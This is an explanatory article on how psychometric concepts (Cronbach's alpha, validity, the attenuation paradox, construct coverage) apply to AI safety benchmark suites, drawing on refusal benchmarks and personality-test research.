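# Internal consistency and narrow coverage in AI safety benchmark suites

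## What internal consistency says about a safety benchmark suite

A safety benchmark suite is a collection of tests for AI language models. Its tests might check whether a model refuses to help with crimes, whether it answers harmless questions that look dangerous, and whether it tells the truth. Developers cite the scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare models. Internal consistency is the degree to which a model that passes one question in a test tends to pass the others. Psychologists have used it since the mid-twentieth century as evidence that a questionnaire or exam gives dependable scores, and AI researchers now apply the same statistics to benchmarks. But internal consistency can also be high because the questions repeat one another, so a suite can give steady scores and still leave out much of what people mean by safety.

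### Ten prompts on one harm, or on ten

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests that a developer might want a model to refuse, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. The numbers are equal because earlier datasets leaned heavily towards some topics. Across ten of those datasets, prompts about self-harm were roughly a third as common as prompts about fraud. An evaluator could draw two ten-request tests from a collection like this, a narrow one made up of the fraud requests and a broad one with a single request from each of ten kinds of harm, including fraud, self-harm, harassment and legal advice. The evaluator then gives both tests to the same panel of models and counts refusals.

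A model that refuses one fraud request will probably refuse the next, so the narrow test measures one tendency ten times, and chance errors average out. Answers on the broad test correlate less strongly because models treat different harms differently. Xie and colleagues found that most models refused most harassment requests, while only one, Gemini-1.5-flash, consistently refused to give legal advice. This variation makes the broad score less steady, but the score includes direct evidence about nine kinds of harm that the narrow test doesn't cover.

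To illustrate this trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of the variance between models on any one prompt comes from a general readiness to refuse harmful requests, 30% from how each model handles that particular kind of harm, and 50% from chance. Two fraud prompts would then correlate at 0.5, and two prompts about different harms at 0.2. If the evaluator ran each test twice, the narrow scores from the two runs would correlate at 0.91 and the broad scores at 0.82. But the narrow score would correlate with general readiness to refuse at only 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the broad score.

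How much the narrow test loses in practice depends on that 30%. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on prompts from 18 harm categories. They concluded that refusal was mostly a single tendency, meaning that models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. The pattern was much weaker on a second dataset, where they called the result borderline. If the harm-specific share were 5% and the general share 45%, the two correlations with general readiness would be 0.90 and 0.94, and the choice of prompts would hardly matter for measuring it.

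Most of the terms used here come from psychology. An *item* is one scored prompt, question or scenario. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with one scoring rule, and a *suite* is several benchmarks, or several behaviours within one benchmark, that an evaluator reports together as a measure of safety. The *construct* is the property the score is supposed to measure, such as honesty or resistance to misuse. A *content area* is one part of a construct, such as fraud or self-harm within resistance to misuse.

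Two items correlate when the models that pass one tend to pass the other, so every correlation depends on which models took the test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that almost every model passed almost every item on three of the four benchmarks of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public suite. That leaves little variation to correlate, though the same items might separate weaker models well. The pool also contained 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one developer often share data and training methods, so they are not independent test-takers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that a model's parameter count predicts its performance so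 strongly that an "ability" extracted from benchmark scores may be little more than a proxy for size.

### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Classical test theory, the oldest of the formal tools, splits an observed score X into a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

A test-taker's true score (T) is the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the test under the same conditions. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores (X), meaning their spread across test-takers, that belongs to true scores, or var(T) / var(X). It describes a group rather than an individual. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) define it in *Part II*, a paper on the theory's best-known index, as the correlation between two interchangeable versions of a test in some population. In the invented example, the narrow test has a reliability of 0.91 and the broad test has a reliability of 0.82.

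Evaluators seldom have two interchangeable versions of a benchmark. They usually estimate reliability from one version, with Cronbach's alpha. In the standardized form that Alkhadim (2022) sets out in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, it needs only the number of items k and their mean correlation r:

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For ten items with a mean correlation of 0.5, the top line is 5 and the bottom line is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which gives 0.91. Length can do the same work as correlation:

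| Items (k) | Mean correlation (r) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 440 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

A benchmark as long as SORRY-Bench would reach an alpha of 0.90 even if the average correlation between its items were close to zero. Safety benchmarks often have hundreds of items, so a high alpha is almost automatic and is weak evidence that the items measure one thing.

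The alpha in the second row of the table is lower than 0.82, the reliability given earlier for the broad test, because alpha is a lower bound on reliability. The gap widens as the items have less in common. Sijtsma and Pfadt illustrate this with a deliberately silly test that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Each part gives nearly the same reading every time, so the reliability of the total is close to 1, but the parts hardly correlate, so alpha is close to 0. A low alpha may therefore mean that the items are noisy, or that they are steady but measure different things.

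Alpha also depends on the average correlation between items and ignores the pattern of correlations. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical rating scales, repeats an old example from the psychologist Cortina, in which a scale has three independent dimensions and items correlate at 0.30 within each dimension. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen, although the longer scale still measures three unrelated things. Psychologists have long made the mistake of reading a high alpha as proof that a scale measures a single construct.

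Overlapping wording also inflates alpha. In Alkhadim's example, a questionnaire on failing a test has one item about the fear of upsetting important others and another about the fear of upsetting one's parents. Parents are important others, so part of the correlation comes from the wording alone. Two benchmark prompts for the same scam email, each naming a different bank, would correlate for the same reason.

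Despite its name, the true score T can include errors, because it is whatever stays the same when the test is repeated, and errors can stay the same too. If an automated judge counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even when usable instructions follow, models that apologise a lot will gain unearned points on every item and in every run. Those points count towards their true scores. Similarly, a model that refuses nearly everything, including harmless questions, will score very well on a test made up only of harmful requests.

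For example, a language model that tends to agree with any statement will agree with every item on a questionnaire scale whose statements all point the same way. Across models, this habit produces the same correlations between items as a real trait would. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes much of the apparent consistency of models on such scales to this kind of response bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas between 0.930 and 0.974 and correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs, for a questionnaire whose results, as the title says, differ from the models' behaviour. The same paper cautions that stability across runs of the same 25 models is no evidence that the structure would hold in a new sample of models.

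### Validity and the two threats to it

Whether a score measures what it is named for is a question of validity. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. On this view, validity depends on how people interpret and use a score, so the same fraud score may be good evidence about fraud and poor evidence about safety. In formulas, validity means the correlation between the score and the construct, as with the 0.60 and 0.85 above. In real cases nobody observes the construct directly, so researchers have to argue for that correlation from other evidence.

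Messick describes two threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that a test leaves out important parts of its construct, as the ten fraud prompts do when presented as a test of safety. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick calls part of this "excess reliable variance", and the judge who rewards apologies is one source of it. Both threats operate in every assessment. High internal consistency doesn't rule out either, and both can increase it. Dropping content areas that correlate weakly with the rest raises the average correlation between items, and so does a scoring quirk that affects every item. Past a certain point, stronger correlations between items can raise reliability while lowering validity, which psychologists call the attenuation paradox.

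The usual way to prevent underrepresentation is to define the boundaries of the construct first, then choose items that represent all its important parts. Messick notes that this reduces depth, since time spent on one complex task leaves less for the others. Benchmark builders often choose items from whatever data is available instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats the items in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In 12.3% of cases, the builders took the whole sample from readily available data, and in another 27.0% they took part of it from such data. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues also note that alignment benchmarks often try to measure contested concepts such as "harmlessness". People who define such a concept differently will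 disagree about what a test of it leaves out.

### Methods for finding structure in scores

*Factor analysis* takes the correlations among scores and looks for a smaller number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would account for them. A score's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related, and whatever the factors cannot explain is treated as specific to that score. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor accounted for 47% of the differences between models across eight benchmarks, and three factors accounted for 77%. Stewart and colleagues distinguish a factor, which is a statistical summary, from a construct, which is a theoretical claim about what produces the answers. Factor analysis covers only the items it is given, so if it were run on ten fraud prompts, it would probably return one clean factor, with no sign that self-harm was missing.

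A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the scores. The first component uses the weights that capture as much of the total variance as possible, and each later component captures as much of the remainder as it can. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. Unlike factors, components make no separate allowance for error in each score. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of this error using simulated answers that all depended on a single tendency. With one answer per prompt, the first component captured 24% of the variance. Averaging ten answers per prompt raised this to 73%. A weak first component may therefore reflect noisy data rather than multiple constructs.

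*Parallel analysis* is a way to decide how many factors or components to keep. Even random numbers produce some large eigenvalues by chance, so the analyst generates many random datasets of the same size as the real one and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds those of the same rank in most of the random sets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept three factors by this rule and two by a version based on principal components. They treat "more than one" as the firm conclusion.

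*Item response theory* models each answer separately. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level on the dimension, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. A model whose level equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination sets how sharply the odds change around that point: a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time when a is 2, and 62% of the time when a is 0.5. Highly discriminating items are the efficient ones, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants a shorter test. But this form of the model assumes a single θ, so the items with high discrimination are those that follow the common dimension most closely. An item from a neglected content area may look poor by this standard simply because it measures something else. Versions with several levels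 per model relax the assumption, at the price of many more numbers to estimate from the same few test-takers.

### Three levels of agreement

Whether a consistent suite overstates how well anyone has measured safety may depend on whether we consider items, benchmarks or the whole suite. Within one benchmark, the issue is whether hundreds of prompts provide much more information than a few dozen. Between benchmarks, it is whether tests that share a label rank the models similarly. Results at these two levels can differ. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, identifies three pairs whose overall scores move together even though separate traits explain the answers to their items better than a shared one would. For a whole suite, it also matters which content areas the benchmarks leave out, and correlations among the scores cannot show this.

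## Mathematical results: how stronger item correlations can lower validity

In the invented comparison between ten fraud prompts and ten prompts on different harms, the more reliable test was the less valid one. Students of test theory usually learn to expect the opposite, because of a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in the early 1900s. Random error in two measures hides part of the relationship between them, so the correlation that a researcher observes is smaller than the true one:

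observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a refusal benchmark has a reliability of 0.81, and a record of how often each model refuses to help criminals in real use has a reliability of 0.64. If the underlying properties correlate at 0.80, the observed correlation will be 0.80 × √0.81 × √0.64, or about 0.58. Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested it by sampling random subsets of the data from pairs of cognitive tasks 1,000 times, and found that low reliability tended to make the observed correlations too small.

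If the second measure is the construct itself, which has no measurement error, the formula becomes

validity = √reliability × correlation between true score and construct

The last term cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.81 has a validity of 0.90 at most. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) reports that textbooks often go further and teach that validity falls as reliability falls. A test developer could easily conclude that higher reliability is always better, and that they should raise it by keeping the items that correlate best with the rest.

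That conclusion holds if the items stay the same and only the noise changes. In the invented example, half of the variance on each prompt was chance. If the evaluator ran every prompt many times and averaged the answers, the correlation between any two fraud prompts would rise from 0.5 towards 1, and the narrow test's correlation with general readiness to refuse would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. The broad test's correlation would rise more, from 0.85 to 0.93. The conclusion may fail when items are replaced, because a true score is specific to a set of items, and the new set may have a true score that correlates less strongly with the construct. This can happen even when a test measures a single trait, and for a separate reason when the construct has several parts.

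Researchers also use Spearman's formula in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. *Reliability and Validity of the Thai Version of the Florida Obsessive-Compulsive Inventory* does this for scales of psychiatric symptoms, using their internal consistency as the reliability. But *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) warns that the assumptions behind alpha rarely hold. It cites a simulation in which alpha could be in the mid-0.50s for a test whose true reliability was 0.70. With an alpha of 0.55, an observed correlation of 0.50 would be corrected to 0.67 instead of the correct 0.60. Evaluators who correct a safety score this way may therefore overstate its validity.

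### The attenuation paradox: many items that act as one

In 1945 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen noticed a problem with the standard advice for making a test reliable, which was to use items that correlate highly with one another, are equally difficult and have a pass rate close to 50%. Taken to its extreme, this advice produces a test on which half of the population gets zero and the other half gets full marks, the distribution in which scores vary most. Gulliksen thought this result plainly undesirable but saw that classical theory gave no reason to reject it. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes both the advice and the doubt from Gulliksen's article.

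Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, calculated how a test's validity changes as the correlation between its items increases. For a test of 100 equivalent items, validity peaked at a correlation below 0.3 and then declined. Jane Loevinger named this effect the attenuation paradox in 1954. She called a property of a test paradoxical if validity does not move steadily in one direction as the property increases. Loevinger, as quoted by Engelhard, wrote that "Reliability is paradoxical," though most psychologists had treated reliability as the most basic virtue of a test.

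The effect appears in a simple example with 100 pass/fail items and a trait that is normally distributed across test-takers. Each item has an underlying continuous tendency, such as how strongly a model leans towards refusing that request, and the model passes if its tendency is above a threshold. Each tendency has a correlation of q with the trait, which is the only source of correlation between items. Each threshold is the median tendency for that item, so half of the test-takers pass it.

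Any two of these tendencies correlate at q². Cutting them into passes and fails changes the correlation between the items to

p = (2/π) arcsin(q²)

The correlation between one item and the trait is 0.798q, because the upper half of a normal distribution averages 0.798 standard deviations above the mean. To get from single items to the total score, give every item a variance of 1. The 100 items then contribute 100 × 0.798q to the covariance with the trait. The variance of the total is 100, one for each item, plus p for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of items. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives

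validity = 100(0.798q) / √(100 + 9,900p)

| Latent correlation (q) | Item correlation (p) | Alpha | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.723 | 0.850 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.988 | 0.954 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.993 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.798 |

Alpha rises all the way down the table. Validity rises with it at first, peaks at an item correlation of about 0.23, and then falls. In the last row, where every item is a perfect indicator of the trait, the test is less valid than one made of 100 weak items with a q of 0.2.

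This happens because all 100 items have the same threshold. When q is 1, a test-taker just above the median passes every item, and so does one far above it. One item would split people into the same two groups, so the other 99 add no information. With weaker items, chance affects which items a person passes, so the average total rises more gradually with ability. When q is 0.5, someone one standard deviation above the mean passes about 72 items on average, and someone two standard deviations above passes about 88, so the total separates them. When q is 0.9, the two averages are 98 and 100.

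This result depends on pass/fail scoring. If evaluators could record each tendency on a continuous scale, items would correlate q² with each other and q with the trait, and validity would equal the square root of alpha at every value of q. Pass/fail scoring cuts the tendencies at a shared threshold, so the items have the position of the cut in common as well as the trait, and that agreement raises alpha.

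### Lord, Humphreys and the size of the problem

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, objected to using an ordinary correlation here because it measures how closely points follow a straight line, and the relationship between the trait and the total score is a curve that flattens at both ends. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) used a curvilinear correlation, which measures how closely the points follow the best-fitting curve. He proved that the curvilinear correlation of score on trait equals the square root of reliability. By this measure, the correlation for the test with a q of 0.9 is 0.997 instead of 0.923, and greater reliability never lowers validity.

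But that coefficient measures how well the trait predicts the score, and an evaluator needs to predict the trait from the score. Lord found no simple formula for the reverse coefficient. None is needed when q is 1, because there are only two possible scores. A curve through two points can't predict the trait better than a straight line, so the correlation stays at 0.798. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, a later reply to Loevinger, Lord (1954) accepted that the paradox still occurs with the correct coefficient, but over a smaller range of item correlations.

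Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests. The table supports this, since validity is still 0.954 at an item correlation of 0.44, which is very high for an exam. But Lord was writing about tests for people. Prompts that a benchmark builder generates from one template, changing only a name or a product, could plausibly correlate much more strongly than exam questions do.

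Other psychologists drew different lessons. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker accepted the mathematics but advised that "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high." The 100-item example gives this advice some support. Validity is about 0.92 or 0.93 at item correlations of both 0.06 and 0.60, so a developer who overshoots the best value has much more room for error than one who undershoots it. By Engelhard's account, Lloyd Humphreys (1956) responded to the paradox by replacing the underlying theory, which assumed that equal differences in score represent equal differences in the trait, with one in which scores only rank people. Engelhard credits this proposal with resolving the paradox but adds that it had anomalies of its own.

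Treating scores as ranks helps when a curve only compresses the differences among high scores and among low scores, but not when scores are tied. If half of the models score 100 and half score zero, ranking them recovers no information about the differences within each half.

### Spreading the difficulty of the items

The obvious remedy is to put the thresholds in different places. Suppose that the pass rates of the 100 items are spread evenly from near 0% to near 100%. A test-taker's score then depends on how many thresholds they clear, even if every item is a perfect indicator of the trait. The same normal model gives these results:

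| Latent correlation (q) | Validity, equal difficulty | Validity, spread difficulty | Reliability, equal difficulty | Reliability, spread difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.950 | 0.933 |
| 0.9 | 0.923 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.977 | 1 | 1 |

Spreading out item difficulties almost eliminates the paradox for very consistent items. For ordinary items, it barely changes validity and lowers reliability somewhat. Brogden (1946), in *Variation in Test Validity with Variation in the Distribution of Item Difficulties*, had found the same pattern. In a homogeneous test of conventional length, spreading the difficulties symmetrically had little effect on validity and a larger effect on reliability.

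A test with varied item difficulties also separates people near any single ability level less precisely than a test with every item aimed at that level, as Lord (1952) points out in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*. *A Theory of Test Scores* compares five hypothetical 100-item tests with a q of about 0.45. The test with a 50% pass rate on every item discriminated best for anyone within 2.5 standard deviations of the average, or about 99% of people. Lord concluded that many tests of the time would improve if their developers narrowed the range of difficulty.

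The spread of item difficulties a test needs depends on who takes it as well as on its items. In *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, Linacre (1996) produced the paradox without changing the items. Linacre simulated a 40-item test whose difficulties covered a range of two logits. (A logit is the unit of θ in an item response model with a discrimination of 1, and a test-taker one logit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time.) Linacre gave the test to 1,000 simulated samples of 114 people, and the trait varied much more in some samples than in others. Validity rose with reliability over most of the range of trait standard deviations. Above a standard deviation of about two logits, reliability kept rising but validity fell, because more and more people were far above or far below all 40 items.

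A pool of AI models that ranges from very small systems to the largest ones could have the same effect. Alpha would be high because the models' scores are so far apart, but the benchmark would give little information about differences among the strongest models, which developers and buyers often want to compare.

### The coverage result: many items on one part of the construct

Psychologists now also use the name "attenuation paradox" for a different problem. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, apply it to scales that become too narrow because their developers select items with a lot in common. Tucker's calculation doesn't involve narrow content, since every item measures the whole trait. The problem of narrow content arises only when a construct has several parts, and it arises even when the scores are continuous and every relationship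 is linear.

Suppose each of k items correlates at c with the construct, and any two items correlate at r. With every item's variance set to 1, the total has a covariance of kc with the construct and a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. Therefore

validity = kc / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

The item correlation r appears only in the denominator, so if c stays the same, validity must fall as r rises. For ten items with a c of 0.3:

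| Item correlation (r) | Alpha | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Each item is equally good evidence about the construct in all three rows. At an r of 0.1, the items mostly provide different evidence, so the total measures the construct far better than any one item. At 0.9, all ten items provide nearly the same evidence, so the total is barely better than a single item. This is why the fraud prompts had lower validity than the broader set.

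Adding items on the same part of the construct would raise validity only slightly. As k grows, validity approaches a limit of c/√r. When r is 0.5, going from 10 items to 1,000 raises alpha from 0.91 to 0.999 but validity only from 0.40 to 0.42.

Developers of psychological tests seem to add more varied items than this when they write longer tests. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) compares 889 datasets and finds that doubling the number of items is associated with a 21% to 23% fall in the share of variance that is random error. That is roughly half the gain the textbook formula predicts, and the paper notes that real added items bring more varied content. Because the comparison is between different tests, it does not show what would happen if developers lengthened any one test. Still, if adding prompts to a benchmark produced the full predicted gain, the new prompts might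 well be repeating the content of the old ones.

Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, found the trade-off in real data. They took ten items from a twenty-item depression questionnaire that 242 patients had answered, and chose five of them in two ways. The five that maximised alpha had an alpha of 0.80 and correlated at 0.33 with a diagnosis from a clinical interview. The five that maximised the correlation with the diagnosis had an alpha of 0.63 but correlated at 0.40, as high as the full questionnaire. Only one item was in both sets. The second set included the item that correlated least with the diagnosis, apparently because it overlapped so little with the others. Smits and colleagues chose the items and calculated these figures on the same patients, so some of the second set's advantage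 may be luck.

Validity can exceed the square root of alpha without breaking the rule that it cannot exceed the square root of reliability. As Smits and colleagues explain, the rule applies to true reliability, and alpha is only a lower bound for it. Ten uncorrelated items with a c of 0.3, for example, would have an alpha of zero and a validity of 0.95, so their true reliability would have to be at least 0.90. This is possible only if each item is nearly free of noise, like the shoe sizes in Sijtsma and Pfadt's test. With a c of 0.3, no set of twelve or more items can be completely uncorrelated, because the formula would then give a validity above 1.

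### When the link to the construct does not stay fixed

The coverage result depends on c staying the same while r changes, but c often changes too. If the construct is the only thing the items share, and their scores are continuous, then r equals c² and the two rise together. Rewriting ten vague items so that c goes from 0.3 to 0.71 would raise r from 0.09 to 0.5 and validity from 0.71 to 0.95. The rewritten test has an alpha of 0.91, the same as the test in the middle row of the table, whose validity is 0.40.

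If refusal is mostly a single tendency, as Zhang and colleagues report, then a benchmark of harmful requests is closer to the case where r and c rise together, at least as a measure of refusal. But safety also includes honesty and sensible answers to harmless questions, so the same benchmark could still be a narrow measure of safety.

Adding variety can also lower validity if it reduces c. If five items in the ten-item test with an r of 0.5 are replaced with questions unrelated to the construct and to every other item, the average item correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.11. The test looks broader, but its validity drops from 0.40 to 0.34. Alpha alone therefore can't prove good coverage when it is low or good measurement when it is high. Items need to differ from one another while still belonging to the construct.

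### Which fault a safety benchmark has

The attenuation paradox applies to a benchmark on which some models refuse nearly everything and others refuse almost nothing. A histogram of the scores would have models bunched at both ends and few in between. In Lord's model, when half of the test-takers pass each item, the histogram takes this shape once q exceeds 0.707, which corresponds to an item correlation of one third.

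Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Lord recommends the same two-humped distribution for an exam that only has to separate passes from fails, because few people then score close to the pass mark. A regulator checking whether models meet one fixed standard could reasonably use only prompts near that standard. A developer tracking gradual improvement between versions needs some prompts that nearly every model refuses, some that few refuse, and many in between.

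The coverage result applies to a benchmark whose items repeat one content area. Its scores can look normal, with models spread smoothly from low to high. For example, fraud requests that range from blatant to subtle would separate the models well but leave self-harm untested. A benchmark can also have both faults, if its prompts all concern fraud and are all equally blatant.

Narrow coverage is harder to detect because an evaluator can calculate r, but not c, from the models' answers. Smits and colleagues could compare their questionnaire with a clinical interview. For a safety benchmark, the nearest equivalent would be evidence of how the same models behave in situations that the benchmark's authors did not write.

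## Evidence from psychological tests of people

Psychologists can often check a questionnaire against something outside it, such as a diagnosis, a spouse's description of the same person, or that person's answers years later. They can therefore see what happens when test builders choose items for their strong correlations with one another. The results mostly support the warning about narrow coverage, though psychologists still disagree about the remedy.

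### Bloated specifics

Raymond Cattell, who used factor analysis to map personality, called the typical failure a "bloated specific". Every questionnaire item has some variance that it shares with no other item, because it covers a particular situation. If a test builder asks one question in ten slightly different ways, all ten versions share that variance, and it appears in factor analysis as a common factor. The factor reflects only one narrow question, though it looks like a broad trait. Ten fraud prompts presented as a test of safety would be a bloated specific.

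Even a two-item scale can have high internal consistency and narrow coverage. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) measures each of five broad traits with two items. According to *A Note on Alpha Reliability and Factor Structure in the TIPI*, the TIPI's developers could easily have measured extraversion with "talkative, verbal" and "untalkative, quiet". Alpha would have been high, but the scale would have measured talkativeness, which is only one part of extraversion. The developers wanted to cover the broad trait, so they accepted low alphas.

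In *Does Item Homogeneity Indicate Internal Consistency or Item Redundancy in Psychometric Scales?* (1991), Gregory Boyle argued that very high correlations between items can be a sign of redundant items and a narrow scale, and that moderate correlations are often better. Other psychologists have recommended specific ranges for the average correlation, two of which Neuendorf quotes in a teaching note, *Internal Consistency Reliability*. Briggs and Cheek (1986) recommended 0.2 to 0.4. Clark and Watson (1995) recommended 0.15 to 0.50, with 0.15 to 0.20 for a broad trait such as extraversion and perhaps 0.40 to 0.50 for a narrow one such as talkativeness. They kept the overall range when they updated their advice in 2019.

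For a ten-item scale, the range for a broad trait gives an alpha of only 0.64 to 0.71. Many reviewers would object to an alpha this low, and Neuendorf reports having had some manuscripts criticised by journal reviewers for low alphas. Benchmark builders cannot adopt these ranges unchanged, because personality questionnaires usually offer several response options and pass/fail scoring lowers correlations, as in the earlier example of 100 items.

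An average also hides the pattern of the correlations. Sijtsma (2009), in *Correcting fallacies in validity, reliability, and classification*, describes constructing datasets with one, two and three factors that all had the same alpha. A six-item test shows how this can happen. In each row below, the fifteen correlations between pairs of items average 0.16:

| Structure of the six items | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | Alpha |
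|---|---|---|---|
| One group of six | 0.16 | none to compare | 0.53 |
| Two groups of three | 0.40 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three groups of two | 0.80 | 0 | 0.53 |

The last row could be a test with two near-duplicate prompts on each of three unrelated harms. Sijtsma concludes that alpha gives no information about how many factors a test contains, whether it is 0.2 or 0.9. To find out whether items measure one thing, researchers should use factor analysis or item response theory, and should treat the result as evidence about validity rather than reliability.

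### Breadth against precision

Asking similar questions does make a test more precise. Lee Cronbach, for whom alpha is named, and Goldine Gleser described the trade-off between precision and coverage in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), using two terms from communication theory. Bandwidth is the range of questions that a test addresses, and fidelity is the accuracy of each answer. In an hour, an employer can measure one skill accurately or ten skills roughly. The better choice depends on the decision. A rough survey of many skills suits a first screening, when the employer can still correct mistakes, while a final decision that depends on one skill calls for an accurate test of it.

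Precision matters most near a pass mark. Even a test with a reliability of 0.91, like the ten fraud prompts, has a standard error of 0.30 standard deviations, so the 95% interval around each score is about 1.2 standard deviations wide. Sijtsma warns that short tests can have good reliability and still misclassify many people, and argues that important decisions about individuals need long tests.

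Shortening a scale can reduce its validity as well as its precision. Credé, Harms and colleagues (2012) studied 437 employees and 355 students in *An Evaluation of the Consequences of Using Short Measures of the Big Five Personality Traits*, and found that very short measures, particularly those with one item per trait, led to substantial underestimates of how much personality influences behaviour. Shortening does not always reduce validity, however. According to *Brief Versions of the NEO-PI-3*, shortened scales of a well-known personality inventory had lower internal consistency, but different observers still agreed about the people they rated. The effect may depend largely on which items remain, as with the two five-item versions of the depression questionnaire that Smits and colleagues compared.

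### Internal consistency and retest reliability as guides to validity

If higher internal consistency generally made scales more valid, the scales with the highest alphas in a large inventory should perform best on outside criteria. McCrae, Kurtz and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Internal Consistency, Retest Reliability, and Their Implications for Personality Scale Validity*, using data from 34,108 people on the NEO inventories. These questionnaires divide five broad personality traits into 30 narrower ones called facets, such as anxiety, warmth and orderliness, each with its own scale.

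One study collected estimates of internal consistency and retest reliability for a set of psychological scales. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions a short time apart. The study compared these estimates with three signs of validity: how stable scores were over years, how heritable they were, and how well different observers agreed about the same person. Two estimates of retest reliability each predicted the validity criteria independently, but none of the three estimates of internal consistency did.

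Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, found much the same with another inventory, which has 25 facets of four items each. They gave it to 416 people twice, about 13 days apart. As their sign of validity they used agreement between people's self-ratings and the ratings of someone who knew them, from an earlier study of 2,863 pairs. Retest reliability had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this agreement across the facets. The result for alpha depended on where the alphas came from:

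| Source of the reliability estimate | Rank correlation with agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Retest, 416 people | 0.69 |
| Alpha, the same 416 people | −0.07 |
| Alpha, 100,318 people online | 0.07 |
| Alpha, the student sample that supplied the agreement data | 0.52 |

The last figure fell to 0.24 when Henry and colleagues controlled for retest reliability. When they controlled for the student alphas instead, the retest figure fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. The Sincerity facet, for example, had one of the highest alphas among the 416 people (0.83) but the lowest agreement between raters (0.20), while the Unconventionality facet had the lowest alpha (0.54) but higher agreement (0.36).

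Each facet counts as one data point in these studies, so the samples are small despite the thousands of participants. With 25 facets, an observed correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.45. Test developers had also already discarded poor items, and the facets' alphas ranged only from 0.54 to 0.85. The findings are therefore good evidence against using alpha to choose between decent scales, but they provide little evidence about scales whose items barely correlate.

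*What personality scales measure* (McCrae and Mõttus, 2019) explains the results by what each statistic counts as error. One item in the NEO scale for angry hostility concerns bitterness and resentment, and another a quick temper. A person can be high on one and low on the other for years. That difference counts as noise in alpha, because the items do not share it, but as real variance in retest reliability, because the person gives the same answers again. *Personality characteristics below facets* (Mõttus, Sinick and colleagues, 2019) found in 6,287 people from six countries that variance unique to single items was stable and partly heritable, and that different raters agreed on it. *The effects of specific and common variance on test-retest* also reports that item-specific variance had much more influence than common variance on retest correlations and on agreement between self-ratings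 and ratings by others.

McCrae and Mõttus conclude that very similar items give one narrow characteristic too much weight in the total score. They suggest one item for each distinct characteristic that a test developer can identify within a trait. For a benchmark of harmful requests, that would mean one good prompt for each distinct kind of request instead of twenty variations on the most familiar kind.

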